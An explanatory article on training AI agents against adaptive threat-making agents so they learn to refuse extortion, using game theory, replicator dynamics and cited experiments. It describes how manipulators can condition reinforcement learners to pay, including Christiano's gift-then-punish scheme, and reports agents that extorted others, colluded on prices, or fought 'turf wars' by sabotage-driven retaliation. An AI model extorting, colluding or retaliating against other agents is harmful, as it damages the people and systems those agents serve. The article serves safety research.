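# Co-training AI agents against populations of agents that learn whether threats pay

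## Threats, refusal and why reward per encounter favours paying

Co-training against threat-makers is a proposed method for teaching an AI agent to resist extortion. A developer trains the agent alongside other agents that can threaten it and that learn from experience whether threatening it pays. They threaten it more often if it tends to give in, and stop if it tends to refuse, because their threats then lose them money. The developer hopes this means the agent does better by refusing. The method belongs to multi-agent reinforcement learning, in which several programs learn by trial and error in a shared environment. Much of its theory comes from game theory and the study of evolving populations.

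In *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026) imagine that Bob has handed some of his business decisions to an AI agent. Alice threatens to spend $100 on advertisements attacking Bob's business unless he leaves the local market. The agent may give in and pull out of the market. If it refuses and Alice carries out her threat, she spends $100 and harms Bob but doesn't get him to leave. One known remedy is to commit the agent never to give in. Oesterheld and his colleagues prefer that the agent learn to care about a harmless substitute that Alice can threaten instead, partly because a commitment to refuse leaves Alice worse off.

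### A small game with numbers

A toy game with invented numbers can show why refusal is hard to learn. A threat-maker meets the trained agent, the one whose response to threats the developer wants to shape. The threat-maker can demand a payment, d = 10. If the agent refuses, the threat-maker always carries out its threat, which does the agent harm, h = 30, and reduces the threat-maker's own payoff by k = 5.

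| What happens | Trained agent | Threat-maker |
|---|---|---|
| No threat | 0 | 0 |
| Threat, and the agent pays | −10 | +10 |
| Threat, and the agent refuses | −30 | −5 |

Once a threat is on the table, the agent's choice looks simple. Paying costs 10 and refusing costs 30, so paying saves 20.

Let p be the payment probability, the chance that the agent pays when threatened. The threat-maker gains d = 10 if the agent pays and loses k = 5 if it refuses, so a threat earns 15p − 5 on average. This is positive only if p is above one third. In general, the deterrence threshold is p* = k/(d + k), and below it the threat-maker loses on average. The agent therefore doesn't have to refuse every threat to make itself an unprofitable target. In this example, refusing slightly more than two in three is enough.

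The harm h does not appear in the formula, so how badly a threat would hurt the agent does not affect whether refusal deters it. On the threat-maker's side, only what it stands to gain and what it would lose by following through matter. If it loses only 1 by following through, the threshold drops to 1/11 and the agent has to refuse more than ten times in eleven. If it loses nothing, no amount of refusing helps. A reader replying to *How to give in to threats without incentivizing them*, an online essay about how often to yield to unfair demands, gave the example of a mortgage. A lender who will repossess the house of anyone who stops paying is acting in its own interest, and a borrower who treats the warning as a bluff will lose the house.

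Refusal, then, is an investment: the agent takes some heavy losses early so that fewer threats come later. Whether it is a good one depends on how soon the threat-makers give up. Over 100 encounters, an agent that always pays loses 1,000. An agent that always refuses loses 30 for each threat carried out before the threats stop. Thirty-three of those cost 990 and thirty-four cost 1,020, so refusing wins if the threat-makers give up after at most 33 carried-out threats. (One third turns up again here, but by accident. This one is d/h, the demand divided by the harm. If the harm were 60, the agent could afford only 16 carried-out threats, while the deterrence threshold would stay where it was.)

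With ten encounters ahead instead of a hundred, the agent can refuse three times before it loses more than it would by always paying. With only one ahead, paying is correct. This is why *Factors of extortion scenarios* separates the isolated threat from the repeated one, where each response is also a signal to whoever might make threats in future. Signalling effects can also point in both directions, according to the same paper, and the toy game illustrates this. The agent loses six times as much from each refusal as the threat-maker does, so by the time the agent has lost 990, its opponents have lost 165 between them.

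Threat-makers could be stubborn too. Within a single encounter, harming an agent that has already refused reduces the threat-maker's reward by 5 and gains it nothing, so the threat-maker needs a reason beyond that encounter to follow through, just as the agent needs one to refuse. A critic of *How to give in to threats without incentivizing them* argued that whatever incentive a target has to refuse regardless of what the threat-maker does, the threat-maker has the same incentive to threaten regardless of what the target does. Some other factor therefore has to favour one side. The critic mentions that cooperation among targets might favour the targets, and allows that other factors may favour the threat-makers.

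This can settle into either of two Nash equilibria, which are combinations of policies from which no player can gain by changing only its own policy. In the first, the threat-maker always threatens and the agent always pays. The threat-maker would give up 10 per encounter by stopping, and the agent would lose 30 instead of 10 by refusing. In the second, the agent would refuse if threatened, so nobody threatens it and it loses nothing. Which equilibrium a pair of learning agents reaches depends on how they learn.

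### What the reward leaves out

In reinforcement learning, an agent acts and receives a number called the reward. An algorithm then adjusts the agent's policy so that actions followed by higher reward become more frequent. The policy is the rule that gives each possible action a probability based on what the agent has observed. Training runs in episodes, which are bounded stretches of interaction over which the algorithm adds up the reward. In the toy game, the policy is a single number, p, and the obvious choice of episode is one encounter.

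Suppose the developer makes the obvious choice and uses per-encounter reward, which counts only what happens within one encounter. Given a threat, the agent's average reward is −10p − 30(1 − p), or 20p − 30. Paying always brings 20 more than refusing, so training makes paying more likely at every value of p, with no slowing at one third. Encounters without a threat bring 0 whatever p is, so they don't push the agent towards paying or refusing, even though the benefit of refusing is that many later encounters contain no threat.

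Let q be the share of encounters in which the threat-makers threaten. The agent's average reward over all encounters is then q(20p − 30). If the threat-makers respond to the agent, q rises with p, and the derivative of the average reward with respect to p is 20q + q′(20p − 30), where q′ is the rate at which q rises with p. The first term is the gain from reducing the damage done by threats that would have come anyway. The second is the loss from additional threats, and it is always negative because 20p − 30 lies between −30 and −10. Per-encounter reward includes only the first term.

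Even with the second term restored, an agent that changes gradually can get stuck paying. Suppose, again purely as a calculation, that the threat-makers threaten exactly as often as the agent pays, so that q = p. The agent's average is then 20p² − 30p, which is 0 if it never pays, −10 if it always pays, and lowest at p = 3/4, where it is −11.25. An agent that starts out paying nine times in ten and changes by small steps therefore improves its score by paying more. The dip is deeper if threat-makers switch abruptly at the threshold. As the agent's payment probability falls from 1 towards one third, its average loss grows from 10 to about 23, then drops to zero once the threshold is crossed. An algorithm that only tries slightly different versions of the same agent may never reach one that refuses often enough to avoid these losses. One way round this is to compare agents with quite different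 policies in a slow outer loop, after threat-makers have adapted to each.

### Christiano's timescale argument

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, described the same failure in *Implicit extortion*, where the manipulator does not need to announce a threat. It sends the target a request for $100 every day and launches a costly cyberattack on any day the target doesn't pay. A person would recognise this as extortion, but a reinforcement learning algorithm learns only that days without a payment go badly, so it learns to pay. In a subtler version, a smear campaign follows every attempt to change a product, and the target may be unable to tell whether someone is manipulating it or customers just dislike change.

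In these stories, paying marks the target as someone worth extorting. Would-be manipulators judge by past behaviour, so paying today causes more demands later, and a target with enough foresight would take that into account. Christiano claims that ordinary reinforcement learning cannot, because the extra demands arrive more slowly than the algorithm adjusts the policy. By the time they come, the algorithm has already rewarded paying many times, and it cannot trace the new demands back to it. (Researchers call this tracing "credit assignment".) He thinks an agent that builds a model of the world and plans with it would do no better, because it would learn that refusing causes harm and would plan to avoid the harm by paying. Such a learner is also easy to extort, because once it has settled into paying, it refuses only when it happens to experiment.

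He calls learning to avoid this "basically impossible" for a reinforcement learning algorithm. That is too strong as a claim about all such training, because the argument depends on comparing two speeds, and a developer has some control over both. Given its assumptions, the argument holds up well. One reader asked who would do the extorting if making threats takes as much foresight as resisting them. The answer in the discussion was humans, AIs trained to imitate humans, and learning agents whose reward happens to encourage extortion. The toy game suggests a simpler answer, which is that only the target needs foresight. A threat against an agent that already pays more than a third of the time makes a profit on average within the encounter itself.

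Another exchange in the same discussion concerned human vindictiveness, which protects people from extortion reasonably well. A developer could build something similar into the reward, for instance by penalising every payment to a threat-maker, and one participant conceded that the argument largely stops applying to such a reward function. But somebody would then have to specify in advance which demands are threats, which can be hard, as in the smear campaign example.

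### Co-training as a proposed answer

Co-training means training two or more agents together, so that each keeps adapting to the others. It is appealing as an answer to Christiano because threat-makers in a simulated environment can adapt quickly, perhaps over a few hundred encounters. When an agent's policy is to refuse, threats then drop soon enough for the training process to connect the drop to that policy.

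The agent's score needs to cover enough encounters for this to happen. If reward is still given per encounter, adding adaptive threat-makers changes how often the agent faces a threat, but the agent still learns from each one that paying saves 20. Training all the agents at once also breaks an assumption of standard single-agent algorithms, which is that the environment doesn't change, because each agent's environment includes other agents that are still learning.

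Nobody appears to have published exactly this experiment. One reader of Christiano's essay suggested starting with a simple grid world in which one agent can cut both agents' rewards by 100, and the other can give up 10 of its own reward to raise the first agent's by 100. The deterrence threshold there would be one half. Without such a test, the evidence is indirect, and much of it comes from a different game.

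### Extortion in the iterated prisoner's dilemma

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players simultaneously choose to cooperate or defect. With the usual payoffs, each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. Defecting gives a player a higher payoff whatever the other does, so mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium of a single round, although both players would prefer mutual cooperation. In the iterated version, the same two players meet repeatedly and can respond to earlier rounds. *Adaptive Dynamics of Extortion and Compliance* explains that cooperation becomes feasible when the players cannot foresee how many rounds there will be.

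For decades researchers assumed that no simple strategy in this game could force an unfair split on the other player. Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, proved otherwise. They call a player's score above the mutual-defection payoff of 1 its surplus, in effect, and an extortion strategy guarantees its user a surplus that is a fixed multiple of the other player's:

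own surplus = χ × the other's surplus, with χ greater than 1.

The guarantee holds whatever the other player does, and the strategy needs to remember only the previous round. Their example with χ = 3 cooperates with probability 11/13 after mutual cooperation, 1/2 after it cooperated and the other player defected, 7/26 after the reverse, and 0 after mutual defection. If the other player always defects, both average 1 a round. If the other player always cooperates, the extortioner averages about 3.73 and the other player about 1.91, surpluses of 2.73 and 0.91 over that baseline. The victim therefore gains about 0.91 a round by giving in, and Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund (2013) note in *Evolution of extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma games* that full cooperation is always a best reply to an extortioner.

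A learner that simply climbs towards a higher score reaches that reply. Press and Dyson simulated one against a fixed extortioner with χ = 5, in ten versions that differed in how easily the learner could change each part of its strategy. All ten ended in full cooperation, with the extortioner scoring 3.94 and the learner 1.59. Press and Dyson had no general proof that this must happen, but every other case they tried ended the same way. A player has a reason to hold out only if it believes the extortioner can change its strategy in response. It can then refuse in the hope of better terms, though refusing lowers both players' scores. If the extortioner has fixed its strategy and, in their phrase, "gone to lunch", holding out achieves nothing. This is Christiano's problem in another setting, and it limits any cure, because refusal can only benefit a player whose opponents learn.

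People seem to resist extortion more than simulated climbers do. *Extortion outperforms generosity in iterated Prisoners' Dilemma* (2015) describes an earlier laboratory experiment in which human players cooperated with extortionate strategies only half as often as with generous ones, so the generous strategies earned more. The paper suggests that the subjects may have had too little opportunity to learn. If so, longer exposure would make people behave more like the climbers, which is a reason for concern about learning agents.

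These results may not fully carry over to threats like Alice's. A player using an extortion strategy doesn't announce its terms, so the other player has to discover them by playing. The extortioner punishes by defecting, which in any single round gives it a higher payoff than cooperating would, whereas a threat-maker who carries out an explicit threat loses k. A player who gives in to extortion still does better than under mutual defection, though worse than under fair cooperation. In the threat game, the trained agent would be better off if it had never met the threat-maker, and the best it can hope for from refusing is to be left alone.

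The closest experiment with learning agents has the same limitation. Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, trained neural networks to play the iterated prisoner's dilemma in episodes of 100 rounds. They first trained an agent against many different fixed strategies until it could identify its opponent within an episode and adapt. Then they froze that agent and trained a second one against it. The second agent learned to extort the first, exploiting its readiness to adapt to draw it into unfair cooperation. When the researchers trained two agents that had learned to extort in this way against each other, both became more cooperative.

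So adaptable agents do get extorted, as one would expect from Christiano's argument, and extortion can subside once both sides are learning. But in that experiment each agent could extort the other, whereas the trained agent in the threat game can only refuse. Weis and colleagues did not test whether refusal alone would end threats by making them unprofitable.

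## How the threat-making agents are set up and what they can learn

Refusal can end threats in a simulation only if the threat-makers lose by making threats that are refused. This rules out a familiar design in which the adversary gains whatever the trained agent loses. In *Reinforcement Learning under Threats*, Gallego, Naveiro and Rios Insua (2018) gave a learning agent a model of its adversary in which the adversary has this kind of reward. That suits their setting, because they use "threat" to mean any interference with the agent's reward, and their adversary demands nothing. In the toy game, however, such a threat-maker would earn 10 if the agent paid and 30 if the agent refused, so it would threaten every time, and the agent would be right to pay.

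Each threat-maker's reward should therefore be what it extracts minus what it spends on carrying out threats. It also helps to vary that cost, k, across threat-makers. An agent that trains only against threat-makers with k = 5 could settle at paying three times in ten, just under the deterrence threshold of one third. For a threat-maker with k = 4, the threshold is about 0.29, so threatening the same agent would be profitable.

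### Commitment and bluffing

In the toy game, harm follows every refusal. A developer can program this in and leave the threat-maker to learn only whether to threaten. Suppose instead that threat-makers bluff, and harm the agent after only a fraction c of its refusals. A refusal then costs the agent 30c on average and the threat-maker 5c, so the deterrence threshold becomes 5c/(10 + 5c). These figures are again a calculation:

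| c | Average cost to the agent of refusing | Cheaper choice within the encounter | Deterrence threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | Pay (10) | 0.33 |
| 0.5 | 15 | Pay (10) | 0.20 |
| 0.2 | 6 | Refuse | 0.09 |
| 0 | 0 | Refuse | 0 |

Threat-makers that follow through half the time are harder to deter than fully committed ones, since the agent has to refuse more than four threats in five, but each refusal hurts it less. If the follow-through rate c is below one third, the agent loses less by refusing than by giving in, even within a single encounter, so ordinary per-encounter reward will teach it to refuse. But it will have learned only that these threats are mostly empty, and would probably give in again once it met a threat-maker that always followed through. A developer who trains the agent against bluffers and then measures how often it refuses will therefore overestimate its resistance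 to threats.

Threat-makers that can choose after each refusal whether to carry out the threat tend to learn to bluff. Carrying it out never increases their reward within the encounter, so if they are rewarded per encounter, they learn not to. Making empty threats doesn't lower their reward either, so they have no incentive to stop. The trained agent then learns to ignore threats in an environment where ignoring them is safe.

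A free threat-maker has a reason to follow through only if its score covers later encounters too. Reinhard Selten's 1978 chain-store game illustrates the problem. A monopolist faces one potential competitor after another, and fighting a competitor loses money but might scare off the rest. In the last round nobody is left to scare, so the monopolist won't fight. Everyone can foresee that, so fighting in the round before is pointless too, and so on back to the start. *Entry Deterrence with Public Signals* (2026) describes the standard solution, which two pairs of economists found in 1982. If competitors are even slightly unsure whether the monopolist is rational, an ordinary monopolist will fight early on to pass for a tough one. The paper adds public news about which type the monopolist is. This news erodes the monopolist's reputation, which makes building one less worthwhile. Deterrence can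 therefore stay incomplete however long the game lasts, although it needn't collapse.

This is equilibrium theory, and trial-and-error learners may behave differently. But it suggests mixing a few committed threat-makers in with the free ones and not letting the trained agent see which are which. The free ones would then have something to gain by carrying out their threats.

Agents can also learn to bind themselves. In *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025), agents propose actions and then decide whether to commit to them. The proposals take effect only if every agent commits, which works for cooperation but would let a target cancel any threat by declining to commit. A version for studying extortion would have to let the threat-maker bind itself alone.

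Threat-makers in co-training need to follow through on their threats reliably, but they must also be able to learn whether to threaten at all. Littman and Stone's *Implicit Negotiation in Repeated Games* (2001) tested stubborn and threatening strategies against Q-learners, which are programs that estimate the long-run value of each action from experience. One of the games was Chicken, where each player does best by standing firm while the other gives way, and both do worst if neither gives way. AT&T Labs-Research slides on the work give the stubborn strategy, Bully, an average of 3.4 against Q-learners, out of a possible 3.5. Godfather, which uses threats to obtain mutual cooperation, averaged 2.8 or 2.9. Two Bullies do badly against each other, but neither backs down, because Bully never learns and so can't be deterred by refusal.

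### Extortion with no stated threat

Christiano gives a numerical example of implicit extortion, in which a manipulator punishes non-payment without announcing a threat. The manipulator repeatedly asks a learning agent for $100 and, whenever the agent doesn't pay, spends $500 to cause it $150 of harm. The agent has already learned to pay, but it explores by trying something else at random one time in ten. Over ten requests, the manipulator collects $900, spends $500 and keeps $400. The agent keeps paying because paying costs it $100 and not paying costs it $150.

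Christiano's general condition is that extortion can be profitable when

payment efficiency × destructive efficiency > exploration rate.

Payment efficiency is the amount the manipulator gains for each dollar the agent gives up, which is 1 here. Destructive efficiency is the harm to the agent for each dollar the manipulator spends to cause it, which is 150/500, or 0.3. The product of the two is 0.3, well above 0.1.

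This is close to the deterrence threshold in another form. With d = 100 and k = 500, the threshold is 500/600, or about 0.83, and an agent that explores a tenth of the time pays with probability 0.9. The manipulator could also demand more, because the agent still learns to pay any amount below the harm of $150. A demand of almost $150 lowers the threshold to about 0.77, so extortion would remain profitable up to an exploration rate of about 0.23. Christiano's condition gives 0.3 because it is an approximation that works best for small exploration rates. Although h doesn't appear in the formula for the threshold, it limits how much a threat-maker can demand from an agent that learns in this way.

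An agent that explores will sometimes refuse a threat by accident, but Christiano doubts that more exploration would protect it. Exploring even 10% of the time is too much for agents that take complex actions, and he thinks destructive efficiencies above 1 are fairly common.

The calculation assumes an agent that already pays. Early in training it rarely does, and punishing every failure would be very expensive. Christiano's manipulator avoids this by first rewarding the agent, sending it $20 whenever it sends $10. Once the agent has learned to send money, the manipulator reduces its payments towards $10. Once the agent pays reliably, the manipulator cuts them further and starts punishing non-payment. A reinforcement learner has as much reason to avoid a punishment as to gain a reward.

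A threat-maker can learn this trick only if the simulation lets it give gifts as well as make demands, and if its score covers enough encounters for later gains to outweigh the early losses. Otherwise the developer will have to script the trick. Including it seems worthwhile, because an agent that has only faced announced threats may learn to refuse anything worded as a threat.

Some birds seem to practise implicit extortion. Great spotted cuckoos and brown-headed cowbirds lay eggs in other birds' nests, and destroy the nests of hosts that throw the eggs out. *Plastic behaviors in hosts promote the emergence of retaliatory parasites* (Abou Chakra, Hilbe and Traulsen, 2014) models this using replicator dynamics, in which a behaviour spreads in proportion to how far its payoff exceeds the average. Ordinary parasites lay 20 eggs in a season and retaliators 18, because retaliating takes effort.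 If all hosts accept foreign eggs, retaliators do slightly worse. If all hosts reject every egg, both kinds fail completely. Retaliators do better only against hosts that reject at first and give in after losing a nest. These hosts accept half of the retaliators' eggs and none of the ordinary parasites'. *Coevolutionary interactions between farmers and mafia induce host acceptance* cites experimental evidence that retaliation can lead real hosts to accept foreign eggs.

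The model keeps cycling: retaliators spread, hosts start accepting at once, retaliation becomes unnecessary, ordinary parasites return, and hosts go back to rejecting. In a larger simulation with 50 parasites and 1,000 hosts, almost all retaliators returned to the same host. Parasites that retaliated and moved on remained rare, presumably because other parasites benefited from the frightened host. The same should hold for threat-makers that choose freely. If they never meet the same agent twice and nobody hears what they did, they only lose by carrying out a threat.

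### Exploration, memory and newcomers

Threat-making agents that learn must discover threats before they can learn to give them up, and they may never discover them. In *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, Tran and Yu (2026) used reinforcement learning to train small language models to set prices against a scripted rival that kept undercutting them. A costly price war would have deterred the rival for ten periods and more than paid for itself, but no model learned to start one unaided. In each of nine runs, the main model tried a price war only 5 to 23 times in roughly 40,000 responses to undercutting, too rarely for training to reinforce it. Q-learners that tried every price learned the strategy in 49 of 50 runs when they had thirty times as much experience as the language models, but in only one of 50 when they had the same amount.

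Following through on a refused threat, like starting a price war, means taking a loss now for a gain later. Tran and Yu also found a partial remedy. When they replaced one response in ten with a price war and trained the model as if it had chosen the war, it learned to wage price wars in all four runs. In three of the four, though, it did so only in situations like those where they had forced it. Threat-makers built from language models will probably need similar forced examples across a wide range of situations. Without them, the agents may make no threats in training only because they never tried any, rather than because they learned that threats don't pay.

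Simpler forms of bullying do appear unprompted. Rachum, Nakar and colleagues (2024), in *Emergent Dominance Hierarchies in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, trained 300 populations of six agents to play Chicken in random pairs. When one agent stood firm and the other yielded, the first gained 5 and the other lost 2. If both stood firm, each lost 10, and if both yielded, neither gained anything. The agents saw only who their opponent was. They settled into pecking orders in which, for each pair, one usually stood firm and the other usually yielded. The 300 populations produced 248 different pecking orders, so who bullied whom depended largely on chance early in training. No agent issues a demand in this game, but those at the bottom learn to accept a loss of 2 to avoid the loss of 10 that usually follows when they stand firm against a superior.

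Language-model agents can also harm each other without being trained to do so. Machine's *Anthropic agents launch "turf wars" and get locked into "conflict loops"* (2026), a trade-press report, describes an experiment in which Anthropic told several agents on one computer system to rewrite the same program in different programming languages. Within four hours of noticing one another, the agents were fighting, having concluded that their rivals were sabotaging them on purpose. They retaliated without making demands, so the experiment shows that they were willing to do harm but doesn't show that they understood extortion.

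The longer a threat-maker's memory, the more refusals it takes to deter it. Suppose a threat-maker keeps a running estimate of the probability that the agent will pay. After each threat, it multiplies the old estimate by λ, a number below 1, and adds 1 − λ if the agent paid. The adversary in one of Gallego and colleagues' experiments tracks its target in much the same way, with a memory of about 1/(1 − λ) observations. In the toy game, threats stop once the estimate drops below one third. If the agent switches from always paying to always refusing, a threat-maker with λ = 0.8 gives up after 5 refusals, one with λ = 0.95 after 22, and one with λ = 0.97 after 37, which is more than the 33 refusals the agent can afford over 100 encounters.

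A threat-maker's short memory can also hurt the agent. After a long run of refusals, two payments in a row are enough to make the threat-maker with λ = 0.8 resume its threats, whereas the one with λ = 0.95 needs eight. Both also have to make occasional threats at random, or they would never learn that the agent had started paying.

The agent has to start over with each new threat-maker. If the newcomer has λ = 0.8 and expects payment at first, the agent has to refuse it five times, losing 150 in total. The agent loses 10 per encounter if it pays, so refusing is worthwhile only if newcomers arrive less often than once every 15 encounters. Letting new threat-makers look up the agent's reputation would remove most of the loss from refusing, but they would need to know which agent they are facing.

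### Who benefits from a refusal

If threat-makers can tell agents apart, they soon leave alone an agent that refuses to pay, and its own score rises. If they can't, they learn only how likely the agents they might meet are to pay on average. Refusal then becomes a public good, because it benefits all of those agents, including the ones that pay.

In a population of 20 agents that each always pay or always refuse, with the usual threshold of one third, threats stop being profitable when at most 6 agents pay, so at least 14 must refuse. A lone refuser only lowers the share that pays from 1 to 0.95, so the threats continue, and it loses 30 each time while the others lose 10. Each further refuser, up to the thirteenth, also does worse than if it had paid. Refusing benefits an agent only if exactly 13 others already refuse, because its refusal then makes threats unprofitable and saves it 10 per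 encounter. If 14 or more others already refuse, its choice makes no difference. An agent that learns by varying its own behaviour and observing its own score will therefore almost never find that refusing helps.

Ransomware victims are in a similar position. *Economic Analysis of Ransomware* (2017) shows that the most profitable ransom falls as fewer people pay, so each refusal helps other victims. *On the Economics of Ransomware* (2017) cites evidence that concessions to terrorist kidnappers lead to substantially more kidnappings, and predicts a similar effect for ransomware, where organisations under severe pressure each decide alone.

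Experiments with learning agents also suggest that identity matters, although none of them tested refusal. When Rachum and colleagues added noise to their agents' view of each other's identities, the pecking orders weakened. In Hughes, Zhu and colleagues (2025), *Modeling human reputation-seeking behavior in a spatio-temporally complex public good provision game*, human groups maintained a shared resource when members could identify each other and failed when they were anonymous. Artificial agents built to care about reputation showed the same difference. Being identifiable therefore helps bullies as well as cooperators. A threat-maker that recognises agents can leave alone those that refuse and concentrate on those that give in, which harms the agents that give in but is the behaviour the training requires.

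The training algorithm can also introduce a shared pool. Tran and Yu's main method runs a group of eight sessions and credits each one with the difference between its score and the group's average. If all eight sessions drew on one pool of threat-makers that couldn't tell them apart, a fall in threats would raise every score equally, and subtracting the average would cancel that gain, leaving only the 20 that a payer saves on each threat. So each session needs its own threat-makers, or at least ones that can tell the sessions apart.

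If one agent instead trains with one threat-maker throughout, the two could reach a peace that is little evidence of how the agent would treat anyone else. Something similar happened in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, where Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026) trained 1,024 pairs of Q-learners to set prices. The pairs learned to keep prices high, and if one agent cut its price the other cut too, which earlier researchers had taken for punishment. But in 960 of the pairs, a forced price increase provoked the same reaction. When the researchers stopped the learning and matched agents with strangers, an index of coordination fell from 0.67 to 0.13. Agents could also have raised their profits by 17.5% on average with the best plan against their own partner, but prices stayed high because none of them tried it.

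Rotating identifiable agents among many threat-makers avoids both problems, but the agents lose more while learning to refuse. An agent that meets ten threat-makers in turn, each with λ = 0.8 and none sharing what it learns, has to refuse fifty times before all of them give up. It loses 1,500 in the process, so refusing beats paying only if its score covers more than 150 encounters.

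## What happens when both sides learn at the same time

In the simplest version of co-training, a developer puts agents and threat-makers into one environment, still rewards each encounter separately, and lets both sides learn. Each threat still teaches the agent to give in, even though threat-makers stop threatening targets that refuse. Two short equations show the result.

### Two equations and a quantity that stays constant

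Let x be the share of threat-makers that threaten, and let p be the payment probability, as before. If both sides follow replicator dynamics, then

x′ = x(1 − x)[pd − (1 − p)k]

p′ = r p(1 − p) x (h − d)

A prime marks a rate of change over time, and r is the agent's learning speed relative to the threat-makers'. The expression in square brackets is the average profit from a threat, which is positive when p is above the deterrence threshold p* = k/(d + k). The term h − d is what the agent saves by paying, which is 20 in the toy game. It is multiplied by x because the agent learns how to answer threats only when it receives one. The factors x(1 − x) and p(1 − p) slow learning when x or p is near 0 or 1, since a behaviour that hardly anyone tries spreads slowly.

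As long as refusing costs more than paying, no term in the equation for p is negative, so the payment probability rises when there are threats and stays constant when there are none. Letting the threat-makers adapt changes how fast p rises but cannot make it fall. Refusal persists only if threats die out before p exceeds p*.

Whether they do depends on the starting point. Dividing one equation by the other removes time, and sorting the terms gives

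[d/(1 − p) − k/p] dp = r(h − d) dx/(1 − x).

Integrating both sides shows that the quantity

(1 − x)^(r(h − d)) / [p^k (1 − p)^d]

keeps the same value throughout training. As p rises, the denominator grows until p reaches p* and shrinks after that, and the numerator has to keep pace. So the share of threat-makers that hold back, 1 − x, grows while p is below the threshold and shrinks once p is above it. If that share approaches 1 in time, threats disappear and p stops somewhere below p*. Otherwise the trend reverses at p*, and training ends with every threat-maker threatening and every agent paying.

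For the toy game with equal learning speeds (r = 1), threats die out only if (1 − x)⁴ is greater than 6.75p(1 − p)² at the start. These figures are a calculation from that condition:

| Payment probability at the start | Threats die out if fewer than this share of threat-makers threaten at the start |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 49% |
| 0.05 | 26% |
| 0.10 | 14% |
| 0.20 | 4% |
| 0.33 or more | Never |

An agent that starts out refusing nine threats in ten has a payment probability of 0.1, well below the threshold of one third, but it stays below the threshold only if threats are already uncommon. If one threat-maker in ten threatens at first, threats die out and the agent's payment probability settles at about 0.19, almost twice its starting value.

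If one threat-maker in five threatens at first, threats fall from 20% to 7% while the payment probability climbs to one third. From then on threatening is profitable again, and the share of threat-makers that do it rises towards 100%. A developer who stopped training at the low point would conclude that the method had worked. (The exponent contains r, so the agent's relative speed shifts all these figures.)

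### Evidence from the ultimatum game

Researchers have trained learning agents together in the ultimatum game, which has a similar structure. A proposer offers to split a sum of money, and a responder accepts or refuses. If the responder refuses, neither gets anything. A low offer works somewhat like a threat, because refusing it leaves both sides worse off.

Coletta, Dwarakanath and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-driven Imitation of Subrational Behavior*, trained a proposer and a responder together on splits of $10, rewarding each with the money it received. The proposer learned to make unfair offers. The responder learned to accept anything, even though the proposer was adapting throughout and would have had to offer more to a responder that refused low offers. The equations predict this outcome for an agent with per-encounter reward.

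Learners that take future reward into account do better. In *Decoding fairness* (2024), two Q-learners play the ultimatum game repeatedly, choosing among a stingy, a fair and an overgenerous split. Each keeps one table of estimated values for proposing and another for responding, and bases its choice on the last offer and the last acceptance threshold. *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm* (2026) attributes the fairer splits in such experiments partly to expected future reward, which encourages responders to hold out for a better offer. But these players take turns in the two roles, whereas the target in the threat game never makes demands of its own.

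*Learning To Be Imperfect* (Gale, Binmore and Samuelson, 1995) is an older paper and the closest theoretical match. It studies an ultimatum game with only two possible offers. A high offer gives each player 2, and the responder always accepts it. A low offer gives the proposer 3 and the responder 1 if the responder accepts, and gives both nothing if the responder refuses. Compared with the high offer, an accepted low offer gains the proposer 1 and loses the responder 1, while a refused one loses each of them 2. In the notation of the threat game, d = 1, h = 2 and k = 2, and with r = 1 the paper's equations match those above. The threshold is two thirds, so low offers earn proposers less on average than high ones if responders accept fewer than two in three.

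The usual prediction for this game is its subgame-perfect equilibrium, in which each player's plan is the best one at every point of the game, even points the players never reach. A responder does better by accepting a low offer than by refusing it, so the theory predicts low offers that everyone accepts. The corresponding prediction for the threat game is that everyone threatens and everyone pays. People in laboratories often refuse low offers, and Gale and colleagues asked whether trial-and-error learning could explain these refusals without assuming that people care about fairness.

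Their replicator dynamics can arise from imitation, without genes. They derive the same equations from a population in which players occasionally compare their payoff with a random aspiration level and copy someone else if the payoff falls short. Neural networks that learn by gradient steps will follow equations that differ in detail, but with per-encounter reward their gradient also favours paying at every value of p.

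### What noise does

Gale and colleagues computed how proposers and responders would adapt in the full ultimatum game with a pie of 40. Proposers could offer anything from 1 to 40, and each responder had a minimum it would accept. All strategies started equally common. Without noise, the usual offer settled at 9, a little over a fifth of the pie, whereas the subgame-perfect offer is 1.

That result could be an artefact. In plain replicator dynamics a strategy can dwindle almost to nothing, and once low offers have nearly vanished, no pressure remains on responders to accept them. So the economists added noise by assuming that a small fraction of players misread the game and adopt a strategy at random. Noisy proposers keep making low offers, and each of these makes refusal costly. Noisy responders keep bringing refusal back. The balance between the two determines the result:

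| Which side is noisier | Usual offer in the long run |
|---|---|
| Responders, by ten times | 9 |
| Neither | 7 |
| Proposers, by ten times | 2 or 3 |
| Proposers, by a hundred times | 1 |

These results hardly depend on the absolute amount of noise. Where the usual offer is 9, many responders would accept less, but enough would refuse that a lower offer would be unprofitable. Refusals are rare because proposers have stopped making the offers that responders would refuse.

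Such runs can look settled long before they are. With 10% noise among proposers and 1% among responders, the usual offer stayed at 7 for a while before falling to 2. The outcome can also depend on where the agents start. In one set of runs where noise depended on what was at stake, responders that all began by accepting an offer of 1 ended up with 1, even if proposers began by offering much more. This is a reason not to start co-training with an agent that already gives in.

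For the two-offer game, Gale and colleagues found an exact condition. Refusal can survive small amounts of noise only if responders are more than 3 + 2√2 times as noisy as proposers, or about 5.8 times. The same reasoning works in the threat game. Let n_T be the noise among threat-makers, half of whose random choices are threats, and let n_A be the strength of the noise that pulls the agent's payment probability towards some value m. When threats are rare, the ones that noise adds balance the ones that threat-makers give up at roughly

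x = n_T / (2[k − (d + k)p]).

These leftover threats push p upwards, while the agent's own noise pulls it back towards m. The two forces cancel when

n_A / n_T = r(h − d)p(1 − p) / (2[k − (d + k)p](p − m)).

In the two-offer ultimatum game, evenly split noise means m = 1/2. The right-hand side then has a minimum of about 5.8, at p of about 0.59. If responders are less noisy than that, the forces never balance and p rises to nearly 1. If they are noisier, p can settle between 0.5 and 0.59, below the threshold of two thirds.

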